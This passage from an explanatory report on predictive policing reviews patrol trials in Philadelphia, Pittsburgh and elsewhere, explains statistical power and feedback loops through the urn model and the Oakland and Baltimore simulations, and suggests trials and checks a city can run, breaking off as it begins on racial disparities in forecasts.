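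In the marked-car districts, the expected count of property crimes was 31% lower than in the control districts. The chance of a property crime in the patrolled area also fell, by about 40%, in the eight hours after the cars left. Neither telling officers about the boxes nor using unmarked cars had a measurable effect. Officers suspected that local people soon recognised the unmarked cars, which kept circling the same few streets.

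None of these differences was statistically significant. The range around the 31% reduction runs from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. In the winter phase, violent crime was 24% higher in the marked-car districts and 56% higher in the awareness districts than in the control districts. Ratcliffe and colleagues warn that these numbers rest on very few crimes and are not evidence that the patrols caused violence. For the same reason, the 31% reduction is not good evidence that the patrols prevented crime.

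The five control districts had 68 property crimes in the areas around their boxes over the three-month phase. A 31% reduction from that level would be about 21 fewer crimes across five districts. Five cars, each with two officers working eight hours a day, used about 7,200 officer-hours, or roughly 340 hours per crime prevented. Any crimes prevented in the following shift would lower that figure.

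The trial also did not test whether the software was useful, because the control districts had ordinary policing, without a dedicated car sent to last year's worst blocks. If marked cars do reduce property crime, a car sent to a spot the analyst had chosen might have done just as well.

### Why small boxes defeat most trials

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Power depends heavily on the number of crimes, and a prediction box has very few. If crime counts vary only by chance and the trial divides its boxes equally between patrol and no patrol, it needs about this many crimes to have 80% power:

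| True reduction | Crimes needed in boxes without patrols | Crimes needed in boxes with patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 23 |
| 25% | 218 | 164 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 |

Halving the size of the effect more than quadruples the number of crimes a trial needs to detect it. In Philadelphia's control districts, at least one property crime occurred inside the three forecast boxes on only about 15 of 450 district-days, compared with about six in the marked-car districts. That 60% reduction amounts to only about nine district-days.

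Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, went back to the Philadelphia trial to work out whether a different design could have detected a reduction of that size. The title refers to Pope Francis's visit in September 2015, which took up so much police time that the property phase could not have run on into the autumn. They calculated power in two ways, with a standard formula and by simulating thousands of random assignments on the actual crime data:

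| Design | Power, standard formula | Power, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| 15 districts with marked cars and five controls | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts, as if the city were the size of London | 32% | 63% |
| Patrol areas five times as large | 36% | over 99% |
| Patrol areas 15 times as large | 85% | over 99% |

The Pope did not cause the problem. Doubling the number of days would have added more crimes to the data from the same ten districts, but the lasting differences between those districts would have remained. Only larger patrol areas clearly solved the problem.

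The two methods give widely different estimates of how much larger the areas must be, and both rest on generous assumptions. Taylor and Ratcliffe assumed that an area five times as large would have a crime on five times as many days, although the software had already picked the worst squares. They also assumed that one car would reduce crime by 60% no matter how much ground it covered. When they tested smaller reductions in the simulation, a 35% reduction was still detectable with areas five times as large.

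Vendors sell small boxes as a sign of precision. A city that buys them will find it much harder to learn whether they work.

### Pittsburgh's weekly switch

The strongest published evidence that forecast-led patrols can prevent crime comes from Pittsburgh, where Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a year-long trial from November 2017. They divided each of the city's six police zones into two halves with similar amounts of violent crime, chose at random which half would go first, and then alternated between the halves each week. In the half whose turn it was, officers received a list of six predicted hot spots, each a square 500 feet wide. The researchers also predicted hot spots in the other half but did not share them.

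Every area spent about half the year in each group, so the comparison did not depend on finding two similar neighbourhoods, and no neighbourhood went without the patrols all year. The design assumes that deterrence wears off within the week, which is reasonable if it usually lasts only an hour or two after officers leave, as earlier research suggests.

Each zone had three chronic hot spots, chosen using the 12-month average, and three temporary ones, where the neural network forecast violence above its usual level. Officers were supposed to spend 15 minutes per shift in each hot spot, mostly talking to people, and averaged 35.5 minutes a day.

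| | Violent crimes without the extra patrols | With the extra patrols | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic hot spots | 80 | 61 | −24% |
| Temporary hot spots | 15 | 10 | −33% |
| All hot spots | 95 | 71 | −25% |
| Adjacent squares | 163 | 149 | −9% |

Fitzpatrick and colleagues report the overall reduction as highly significant. A simple comparison of 95 crimes with 71 is less certain, since a gap of that size is about 1.9 standard errors and would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Their regression gives a much narrower margin of error, probably because it estimates the variation in crime from more than 360,000 weekly observations, nearly all from quiet squares, where counts vary far less than in hot spots. The design is sound and the result is still the best of its kind, but it is good evidence rather than proof.

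The Pittsburgh trial gives much less support to sophisticated forecasting. Nineteen of the 24 prevented crimes were in chronic hot spots, which were chosen using a 12-month average that an analyst could calculate in a spreadsheet. In tests before the trial, that average captured more violent crime than any of the nine more complicated methods when police could cover no more than 3% of the city. The other five prevented crimes were in hot spots chosen by the neural network, where crimes fell from 15 to ten, a drop that could easily be chance.

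Foot patrols were associated with less violence, but car patrols were not. Officers on foot stayed about 15 minutes and those in cars about five, so the extra time may explain the difference. Officers also chose whether to walk or drive, so there could be other explanations. In Philadelphia, marked cars appeared to reduce property crime, so the best type of patrol could also depend on the offence.

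The programme took 7,744 officer-hours, or about 320 for each violent crime prevented, and cost just under $300,000. Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated the benefit to society at $3.4 million. They put the cost of a murder at $10.5 million, so one murder more or less during the trial would have changed the estimate greatly.

### How much patrol, and where the crime goes

Researchers call the amount of patrol a place receives its dosage. Comparing dosage across trials makes some of the results look odd:

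| Trial | Patrol per hot spot | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia foot patrols (an earlier experiment) | 16 hours a day, five days a week | 23% less crime |
| Dayton, Ohio, foot patrols | Two hours per shift | No significant fall in violent crime |
| Pittsburgh | 35.5 minutes a day | 25% less violent crime |
| Los Angeles, ETAS map | 31 minutes a day | 7.4% less crime in the whole division |

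Pittsburgh's officers apparently reduced crime as much in half an hour as Philadelphia's did in 16 hours. Short visits may be more efficient, since the first few minutes of police presence probably matter more than the tenth hour. Small trials also tend to produce exaggerated estimates, because a modest effect is usually detectable only when chance makes it look larger. A city planning to use Pittsburgh's patrol times should expect crime to fall by less than 25%.

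The time patrols spend in their target areas rarely matches the plan. In Philadelphia, observers rode along on 101 shifts and noted what the car was doing every 15 minutes. The share of cars in their assigned areas reached half or more for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. Cars broke down, and officers who made an arrest were often gone for the rest of the day. Ratcliffe and colleagues counted all crimes during the shift, whether or not the car was there, because a department that adopts the programme will also lose patrol time to breakdowns and arrests.

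Patrols can shift crime to other places or times. When researchers asked more than 130 offenders what they would do if two police cars drove past in a short time, 63% said they would go elsewhere or wait for another time, and 23% said they would give up for the day. But patrols can also reduce crime in nearby areas, an effect called diffusion of benefits.

In Pittsburgh, the 24 prevented crimes probably did not all move to the adjacent squares. If they had, those squares would have had about 187 violent crimes in the patrol weeks. They had 149, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The data cannot show whether some crimes moved further away, because 24 crimes are only 1.6% of the city's yearly total, too few to detect.

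Larger experiments can also measure effects beyond the targeted streets. Blattman, Green and colleagues studied more police patrols and better city services on high-crime streets across Bogotá. The direct effects were modest, and property crime appeared to move to nearby streets. Other research on hot spots has more often found that crime also falls nearby (diffusion) than that it moves there (displacement), so a city should measure both.

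### The riskiest place may not be the best place to patrol

All the forecasting methods rank places by expected crime, but a police department would like to rank them by how much crime patrols would prevent, which gives a different list. Suppose the forecast is ten robberies a year in one square and six in another. Patrols would prevent a tenth of the robberies in the first square, because most happen inside a shopping centre with its own guards. They would prevent a third of those in the second, which all happen on a dark footpath. Patrolling the second square would therefore prevent two robberies a year and patrolling the first only one, but a department following the forecast would patrol the first.

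No model can estimate from crime records alone how the effect of patrols differs between kinds of place, because the records contain no information about what patrols would have stopped. HunchLab's estimates of preventability applied to types of crime, not to places. Estimating this difference properly takes a trial that randomly assigns which places get patrols, then compares the effect across kinds of place.

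In Pittsburgh, extra patrols reduced violence by a larger percentage in temporary hot spots than in chronic ones. But chronic hot spots had so much more violence that similar patrols in the same number of places prevented 19 crimes there, compared with five in temporary hot spots, so the riskiest places were also the best ones to patrol. Before the extra patrols, officers were already visiting chronic hot spots about twice as often as temporary ones, which might explain part of the gap in percentages. In a city that already patrols its riskiest places heavily, additional patrols could prevent more crime elsewhere.

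### Milan, risk terrain modelling and the wider record

Some forecasts help police catch offenders rather than deter them. In Milan, a program called KeyCrime links shop and bank robberies that seem to be by the same people and predicts where and when they will strike next. Two national forces, the Polizia di Stato and the Carabinieri, took turns patrolling the same parts of the city, but only the Polizia had the software. The rota was unrelated to the robberies, so which force was on duty for a given robbery was almost random. The Polizia solved a larger share of the robberies during its shifts, and the advantage appeared in the later robberies of a series, when the program had data from earlier ones.

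This is some of the better evidence that prediction can help police, but only for a narrow task. Repeat armed robbers leave witnesses, camera footage and a recognisable method, and arresting one can prevent many later robberies. A city can't expect similar results from software that ranks map squares by their risk of theft from cars.

At least 25 studies have tested how well risk terrain modelling maps predict where crime will occur, mostly with good results. There is less evidence on whether using the maps reduces crime. The Rutgers researchers who developed the method have worked with police in several US cities, including Newark and Colorado Springs. They compared flagged places that received a tailored response with similar places that did not, and reported less crime in the flagged places. Those comparisons were not randomised, and the researchers were evaluating their own method. The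 responses also varied from city to city, so any reduction might be due to the extra patrols, the checks on businesses or the map.

A city could test risk terrain modelling more cleanly than it could test a nightly forecast, because the list of flagged places stays the same from week to week. It could list 40 flagged corners, choose 20 at random for new lighting or repairs to vacant buildings, and compare crime at the two sets over the following years. The other 20 corners could get the work later.

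*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review of place-based forecasting, sorted 161 studies by the strength of their design. Only six were in the strongest group, which had tested a forecast in real policing and checked for displacement. A second group had tested forecasts in the field without checking for displacement. The rest had measured accuracy on past data or looked for variables that might predict crime. The six were ranked strongest for their methods, whether or not crime fell. Most of the 161 studies did not test forecasts in the field, so a vendor who cites the total is mostly citing work that cannot show whether forecast-led patrols reduce crime.

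Newer trials do not seem to have filled the gap. All the US trials described above ended by 2018, and none tested SoundThinking's ResourceRouter in its current form. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of an expert workshop, reports that one participant still called for randomised trials to validate place-based models. Hot spots policing in general has a stronger record, and CrimeSolutions rates it "Effective", the site's highest rating, for reducing overall crime.

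### A trial a mid-sized city could run

Suppose a city of 150 square kilometres records 4,000 burglaries, robberies, car thefts and thefts from vehicles a year. Its council wants to know whether patrols would prevent more crime if they followed a vendor's forecast map instead of a free map of last year's counts.

A city can't find out whether patrols prevent more crime with a vendor's map than with a free one by switching between the two and watching the crime rate. Suppose the city has 4,000 of the targeted crimes a year, the free map's patrol areas contain 15% of them and the vendor's contain 18%, and patrols prevent a quarter of the crime in either set of areas. Patrols would prevent 150 crimes a year with the free map and 180 with the vendor's. The difference of 30 is less than 1% of the city's total, and detecting it reliably would take data on more than 550,000 crimes, or about 140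 years.

The city can run a silent test to measure how much more crime the vendor's map captures, and a patrol trial to measure what share of the crime in a flagged area patrols prevent. Multiplying the two results gives the number of crimes the subscription would prevent each year, 30 in this example, which the council can compare with the price. This assumes that patrols work equally well in the areas each map flags.

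The patrol trial could borrow Pittsburgh's weekly switch, with larger areas to get more crimes:

1. Each week, the analyst ranks areas 300 metres square, four times the size of a usual prediction box, by crimes over the past 365 days. The top 50 cover 3% of the city.
2. A random draw splits each police division in two, and the halves take turns. About 25 areas get extra patrols in any week, and officers do not receive the list for the other half.
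3. Each listed area gets one 15-minute visit per shift, on foot where possible. That comes to about 6,800 officer-hours a year, or just under four full-time officers, plus travel.
4. Officers' radios or phones log their location, so that the city knows how much patrol each area actually received, including the areas that were not on the list.
5. The analyst counts victim-reported crimes of the four types in the listed areas, in a ring around each one and in the whole division. Areas next to the dividing line between halves stay out of the main comparison.
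6. The main result compares areas by whether they were on that week's list, even if officers missed some of the visits.

If the 50 areas account for 15% of the city's crimes, they have 11 or 12 a week, half of them in areas without extra patrols. To detect a 25% reduction, the trial needs 218 crimes in those areas without extra patrols, which would take about 38 weeks. It should run for a full year, because crime counts vary more than chance would suggest and some planned patrols will not happen. A town with a quarter of this crime would need about three years, so it would do better to run a joint trial with its neighbours.

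Someone outside the police department and the vendor, such as a university, should run the random draw and analyze the results. Before the trial starts, the city should publish its length, the crime types and the main comparison, so that nobody can later report only the best four months, as a vendor could with Shreveport. The city should also publish the minimum number of crimes the software must help prevent for it to consider buying it.

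## Testing for feedback loops

A forecast can do well in an accuracy test and still mislead a city about where crime happens. The test compares the forecast with police records, and officers who followed the forecast may have produced some of those records. In a feedback loop, forecasts direct patrols, patrols produce records, and those records shape the next forecasts.

### How the cycle works

Suppose the software flags a square because officers made two drug arrests there last month. A patrol car then spends an extra half-hour there each shift, and the officers find a third offence. Their report raises the square's predicted crime rate, so it stays on the list. Another square across town has just as much dealing but gets no extra visits, so officers record no new offences there and it falls in the ranking.

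The cycle needs three conditions at once:

- Some of the records depend on where officers go.
- The software retrains on those records.
- The department concentrates patrols on the squares that rank highest.

The ETAS model comes from earthquake forecasting, which does not meet the first condition. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the journalist Haskins's explanation that seismographs are everywhere and so detect an earthquake wherever it happens. Patrols detect crime where they are sent, and the department keeps sending them to where they last recorded it.

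Crime records depend more on patrols for some offences than for others. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, treats the loop as a greater risk for offences that officers discover themselves, for instance through stop and search. The planned crime map of England and Wales starts with knife crime. If it counts knives that officers find in searches, the count will rise wherever they search more.

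Reported crime depends much less on patrols, but it still depends on them somewhat. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, a doctoral thesis on police forecasting, cites economist Steven Levitt's study of 26 large American cities. In that study, a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.5% rise in the rate at which victims reported household thefts.

Patrols can also lower an area's predicted risk. If they prevent burglaries in a flagged square, fewer are recorded there and the square drops off the list. In the Pittsburgh trial, recorded violence fell by a quarter in the hot spots that got extra patrols, so a model retrained on those weeks alone would have ranked them lower. This feedback moves patrols around instead of keeping them in one place.

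### Two areas and one officer

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, by Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, reduces the cycle to a model simple enough to solve. A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each crime record, red for A and black for B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes in, but no ball is added for the other area that day.

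Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, and the officer discovers a crime on half of all visits to either. Because of earlier patrols, the urn starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B. Over the next 100 days, the officer makes about 60 visits to A and 40 to B, and discovers about 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. The urn now holds about 90 records from A and 60 from B, which is still 60:40. The 50 new records are all genuine, but on average they do not correct the starting error.

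Results vary between runs of the model because a chance cluster of recorded crimes in one area sends more patrols there. A's long-run share of patrols follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With 60 and 40 records at the start, the average share is 60%, and about 95% of runs end between 50% and 69%. With only 6 and 4, the average is the same but the range is about 30% to 86%. The true crime rate doesn't affect any of these figures.

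Now suppose that crime differs slightly, so the officer discovers a crime on 50% of visits to A and 40% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues' target is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which here means 56% for A. Even when patrols reach that split, A supplies 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28 records a day and B supplies 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.18, so 61% of the new records come from A. A's higher crime rate affects the records twice, through the officer's success on each visit and through the number of visits. In the long run, every patrol goes to A. The same happens with rates of 11% and 10%.

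That result describes the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. If the urn starts with 50 records from each area and keeps every record, A's share takes about three years to reach 60% and more than 90 years to reach 75%. If the model uses only the last 365 days of records, A's share reaches 90% in about five years on average. A short window drops records from a period of misconduct sooner, but it also speeds up the loop.

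Splitting patrols in proportion to records also creates a weaker feedback loop than sending officers to the highest-ranked areas, as most departments do. If the officer always goes to the area with more records, and A starts with 60% of them and B with 40%, every patrol goes to A from the first day, even if both areas have equal crime. After a year, a model that uses the last 365 days of records would have none from B.

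### Correcting the records

The simplest correction divides each area's discoveries by its share of the patrols. In the equal-crime example, 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 and 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50, so the corrected figures are equal. The correction also works after patrols have become very uneven. Suppose A gets 90 visits in 100 days and B gets 10, with discovery rates of 50% and 40%. The officer finds 45 crimes in A and 4 in B. The corrected figures are 50 and 40, so A correctly has 56% of the corrected total.

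Ensign and colleagues use an equivalent method that discards some records at random before they reach the software. The larger an area's share of patrols, the more of its discoveries the department discards. A city can do this without the vendor's help because the method changes the data, not the model.

However, the corrected figure for a rarely visited area is unreliable. Two fewer discoveries in B would halve its figure from 40 to 20. If B gets no patrols, there are no discoveries to correct, so the method only works when officers spend at least a little time in every area.

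Reported crime weakens the loop because residents call from both areas, wherever the officer is. The model can give discovered and reported crime different weights, which add up to 100%. If residents report crime at the same underlying rates, 0.5 and 0.4, A's long-run share of patrols depends on the weights as follows:

| Weight on discovered crime | Weight on reported crime | Long-run share of patrols sent to A (correct share: 56%) |
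|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 10% | 75% |
| 99% | 1% | 96% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

In this example, a forecast that gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes is only slightly off, and the loop becomes severe only when discoveries dominate. Drug possession is close to the bottom of the table and burglary close to the top. The error grows with the difference in crime between the areas, and a forecast is most useful when that difference is large. The table assumes that victims in both areas report crime at the same rate, but the Bogotá figures show that they may not.

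### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac tested these ideas on real police records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To find out how biased the records were, they needed an estimate of drug crime that did not come from the police. They built a synthetic population of Oakland, California, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. They then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each square used illegal drugs.

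Estimated drug use was spread across the city roughly in line with population, but police drug records were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two areas have mostly non-white and low-income residents, and had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to see which squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. It flagged the areas that already dominated the records. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group. The test had involved no feedback up to this point, and the forecast reproduced the bias already in its data.

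To simulate feedback, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in any square the algorithm flagged, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime rates between flagged squares and other squares grew wider than it did without the extra crimes.

The 20% increase is an assumption, so the test shows what would happen if officers found more crime in flagged squares, not whether they do. The assumption also limits the feedback, because even a square flagged every day could have at most 20% more records than it would otherwise have had. The loop in the Oakland test was therefore much weaker than in the urn model, where patrols produce all the new records.

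A common objection is that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to where drug crime happens. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a US nonprofit, Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents were for possession and that research suggests most drug use takes place indoors. This is a fair defence of the map as a guide to drug use, but it is less convincing for street dealing, which neighbours complain about and a patrol could see. As HRDAG points out, the feedback test does not depend on the survey, because adding records in flagged squares would distort even a perfect dataset.

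### The reply that PredPol did not forecast drug crime

The legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson called the Oakland study hypothetical in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. He wrote that Oakland does not use PredPol, and that PredPol does not predict drug crimes or use arrests because the company knows the results would be discriminatory.

Oakland did not use the software, and the study did not depend on the city using it. Lum and Isaac answered Ferguson in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, describing the study as a demonstration of the potential for bias.

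The point about arrests is partly wrong. The Oakland dataset contained crime reports, including drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest, and HRDAG says this is very similar to the type of data PredPol uses.

The point about drug crime is mostly right, with exceptions. Plausibly Exogenous (2021), a newsletter on research designs, reports that the software in one large US jurisdiction initially used aggravated assault, car break-ins, car theft, robbery and shots fired. But Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist, who was selling the software to the San Francisco police, listed drug crime among the things it could predict. Isaac also quotes the writer Cathy O'Neil's account that Kent Police included nuisance offences, which officers often discover themselves, when they tried the software in 2013.

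Lum and Isaac also cite the federal forecasting contest as a sign of demand for drug forecasts, but this is weak evidence because none of the contest's four categories was specifically for drugs.

The reply therefore clears a PredPol system that runs on burglary and car theft of the fault in the Oakland simulation. It does not clear every PredPol system, because the crime types are a setting. In the jurisdiction that Plausibly Exogenous describes, the system added residential and commercial burglary to its list while the police were using it. Adding burglary did not create a feedback problem, but adding drug possession would have. A city should therefore ask for notice of any change to the list.

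### Baltimore: forecasts against density maps

The Oakland study did not show whether forecasting software is worse than the hot spot maps police already use. Semsar and colleagues compared them in a simulation of Baltimore, using real crime records. They distributed officers among the city's neighbourhoods each day for 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019, with one of three methods:

- a PredPol-style forecast, trained on all available records since the start of 2018
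- a density map of the past month's crimes
- a density map that used the same long history as the forecast

After each simulated day, each method received data only on the crimes that officers had detected and, in some scenarios, those that victims had reported. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes covered (aggravated assaults or all crimes) and the reporting rate (zero or 40%). They ran each of the eight scenarios 20 times.

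The PredPol-style forecast did best on average. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five scenarios when the researchers compared shares of police, and in six when they compared police with crime. But its results got worse over time in more of the scenarios than those of the long-history map:

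| Scenarios (out of eight) in which this got worse over 300 days | PredPol-style forecast | One-month density map | Long-history density map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of police share between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Share of crimes detected | 5 | 6 | 3 |

On the last day, the long-history map was the most accurate method in six of the eight scenarios. A single day is a noisy comparison, but it gives buyers a reason to look at the results at the end of a pilot as well as the average. The density map's slower drift also fits the urn model, in which more old records make the shares harder to change.

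The direction of the drift depended on which crimes were included. With aggravated assault, the PredPol-style forecast moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, it moved them towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and the neighbourhoods it most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton, both mostly White. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. A council therefore can't assume it knows which residents a loop will affect before testing its own city's data.

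Feedback was also less steady than in the urn model. When victims in a new area began reporting more crime, officers moved there, and the racial gap could shrink before growing again.

The simulation probably exaggerates feedback. Each simulated officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, so two officers had a 75% chance. In real police data, officers on the scene supply only a small share of crime reports. In the simulation, patrols also never deterred anyone, and victims reported crime at the same rate everywhere. The comparison between the three methods is more useful than the size of the drift, since all three were tested under the same assumptions.

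### Model, data or too few patrols

Researchers disagree about the source of the drift. Akpinar and colleagues attributed it to the data, because their forecasts for a simulated Bogotá went wrong even though the simulation included no patrols. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, attributed it to the forecasting model, arguing that software built on the idea that one crime triggers another nearby will find clusters even where none exist.

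Researchers scattered invented crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so every square was equally dangerous. The simulated police recorded about 30% of crimes by default, and a larger share in squares where the PredPol algorithm forecast more crime, to represent extra patrols. The software retrained every day. Biased hot spots appeared by day 10, and by day 48 the records had split into two groups of squares, one heavily policed and one not. A few squares had more crime than usual by chance, and the patrols that followed kept their recorded crime high.

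Further runs by Chapman and colleagues weaken the claim that the model alone is responsible. When patrols generated no records, the algorithm correctly treated the random crimes as background and no hot spots formed. When patrols increased recording only slightly, the squares did not split into groups either.

The amount of crime also affected the feedback loop. One run had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per square, while the Southwest division of Los Angeles recorded about eight a day across some 1,500 squares. With realistic numbers of crimes, the loop was weaker and the results were inconclusive. Chapman and colleagues call this dataset "Kent-like", although they took its crime profile from Hackney, in London.

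Semsar and colleagues object that hot spots could have formed because police went to only the ten top-ranked regions, so the cause might be limited police resources rather than the model. Their description does not quite match the published method, which increased recording on a sliding scale across the grid. Their stronger point is that the run without police records changed the data but not the model.

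The urn model only counts records and has no theory of repeat crime, yet its patrols still concentrate in one area, so a feedback loop doesn't require the earthquake model. Chapman and colleagues' own test shows that patrol-generated records are necessary. Limited patrols also matter, because a force that could watch every square equally would have equally complete records everywhere. The choice of model mainly affects the speed of the drift and sometimes, as in Baltimore, its direction. Replacing PredPol with a hot spot map therefore would not remove the loop if both used the same drug arrests.

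### Evidence from real police work

No published study appears to have followed a complete loop in a real city, from a forecast to a patrol to a new record to a changed forecast. The existing evidence covers separate steps in that loop.

The link from patrols to records is well supported for discovered crime. Isaac describes a change in how New York's police enforced marijuana laws in the 1990s. Arrests for possession in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Housing police arrests rose from zero to 3,769 over the same period, while transit police arrests fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003. It is very unlikely that public marijuana use increased 21-fold or moved from the subway to housing projects on that scale. Commanders made this change without forecasting software, but a model trained on the arrests would have treated the new pattern of enforcement as a change in crime.

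For crimes that victims report, the field evidence points against a runaway feedback loop. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, used features of how a large US jurisdiction ran its forecasts to isolate the effect of extra police presence in prediction boxes, and found that it reduced serious property crime. If patrols reduce recorded crime in an area, those records cannot drive a runaway loop, though they can cause officers to be sent elsewhere too soon.

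The Los Angeles trial could not have shown whether a feedback loop existed. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on days with the two kinds of map to examine who gets policed, but did not track whether those arrests changed later forecasts. The model forecast only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, so drug arrests in the boxes would not have fed back into it.

Forecasts might also change how officers write up crimes. Isaac tested this in the same three Los Angeles divisions using the last digits of monthly property crime counts, because people who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. In North Hollywood the digits became less evenly distributed after the trial, but the trend was borderline significant (about 1.9 standard errors), and the other two divisions had no clear trend. Monthly counts for small areas are probably often in single figures, so low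 digits would be common even without manipulation. The evidence is too weak to support an accusation, but the possibility is worth checking.

### Checks a city can run

A department can start with the location log that a patrol trial also needs. It can divide the number of crimes officers discovered in each square by the hours they spent there to get a rate per hour of patrol. In the earlier example of two parks, ten drug offences in 200 hours and two in 40 hours both work out to five per 100 hours, so the parks should rank equally. The log has to include ordinary driving as well as directed visits, because officers discover crimes on both.

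Patrol logs contain no data on squares that officers never visit, so the department should also send some patrols to places chosen at random. If it makes two 15-minute visits to each of 20 boxes a shift, it could replace two boxes with squares drawn at random from the whole city, which would take about 1,100 officer-hours a year. At a rate of one drug offence discovered for every 20 hours in the flagged boxes, officers should find about 55 a year in the random squares if offending is equally common there, and about 11 if it is five times as common in the flagged boxes. Random variation is very unlikely to hide a difference that large.

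Officers should not know which boxes are random, since they may search harder in a place they believe is dangerous. A city can also vary at random which places get patrols, as Mohler and colleagues did in Los Angeles. Each shift, it could leave four of the flagged boxes off the officers' list and compare them with the other flagged boxes:

| Crime in patrolled boxes, compared with the withheld ones | Likely explanation |
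|---|---|
| More discovered crime, same reported crime | Patrols are producing records, so the loop could start |
| Same discovered crime, less reported crime | Patrols are deterring crime |
| More discovered crime, less reported crime | Both are happening, and a combined count would hide it |
| No difference in either | Patrols are having little effect, or the test is too small |

The comparison would take months, because most boxes have no recorded crime on most days. The withheld boxes would still get some ordinary patrol, which the location log would record.

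The quickest check needs no change to patrols. The analyst runs the forecast twice for the same shift, once with all records and once with only those from victims and witnesses, and counts how many boxes appear on both lists. If 18 of the 20 boxes match, patrol-generated records make little difference to where officers go. If only eight match, those records largely determine where officers go, and the analyst should map the 12 boxes that changed. Repeating the check every month shows whether the overlap is shrinking, as it would in a feedback loop. Victim and witness reports do not show the true distribution of crime, because some areas report less than others, but patrols did not generate most of them.

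If the vendor will not run its model twice, the city's analyst can run a 365-day count twice instead. The results will not exactly match the product's, but a large difference between the two counts is a good reason to press the vendor. The analyst can also copy the Oakland test by adding 20% to the records in flagged squares, retraining the model and counting how many flagged squares change.

Before buying a system, a city can simulate a year or more of use on its own records, as Semsar and colleagues recommend. It should use its own patrol logs to estimate the chance that officers detect a crime, because the 50% chance used in the Baltimore simulation would make almost any system look dangerous. It should also simulate an ordinary hot spot map with the same records, because the map it already uses may drift just as much.

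These checks all depend on knowing who started each record. If a department can't tell, and so leaves out the crime types that officers mostly discover, it will have no forecast for drug dealing. It will have to use other information to decide where to patrol for it, such as residents' complaints or overdose data from the ambulance service.

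## Measuring which residents get the extra policing

Place-based forecasts are meant to concentrate patrols, so some residents will see more of the police than others even if the records are sound and no feedback loop forms. Whether the patrols are a burden or a service depends on what officers do and how much crime they prevent. A council can measure both, but the same patrols can look fair on one measure and unfair on another.

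### Five counts that can disagree

A city should break each of these down by neighbourhood and, where the records allow, by racial group:

| Count | Where the figures come from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions per resident | The vendor's dated forecasts | Officers may ignore the boxes, and some boxes cover car parks where nobody lives |
| Patrol minutes per resident | Officers' location logs | A minute spent chatting to a shopkeeper counts the same as a minute spent searching someone |
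| Stops per resident | Stop records | The people stopped may live elsewhere, and officers may not record brief stops |
| Arrests per resident | Arrest records | Arrests are much rarer than stops, and many follow a call or a warrant |
| Crimes prevented per resident | A patrol trial | Nobody can observe these directly, and estimates for one neighbourhood are very uncertain |

*Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) used phone location data to follow nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities for ten months in 2017. Officers spent about 3.6% more time in neighbourhoods where the Black share of residents was ten percentage points higher. Much of this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for population, income, education and homicides.

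Chen and colleagues split the arrest gap in the six cities with public data on where arrests happened. After similar adjustments, about 57% of the gap came from officers spending more time in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, and 43% from officers making more arrests per hour there. These figures cover all patrols, whether or not software directed them. A forecast directly changes only where officers spend time, so a city that counts only arrests can't tell whether to change the forecast or the officers' conduct.

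### PredPol's predictions in 38 places

Predictions are the easiest of the five to count, if someone can get them. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation with Gizmodo, was the first independent analysis of real PredPol forecasts across the country. A page on the Los Angeles police website linked to the company's cloud storage, which had no password, and the journalists downloaded 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions from it. They kept the 5.9 million from 38 US cities and counties that had at least six months of data and whose dates of use they could confirm.

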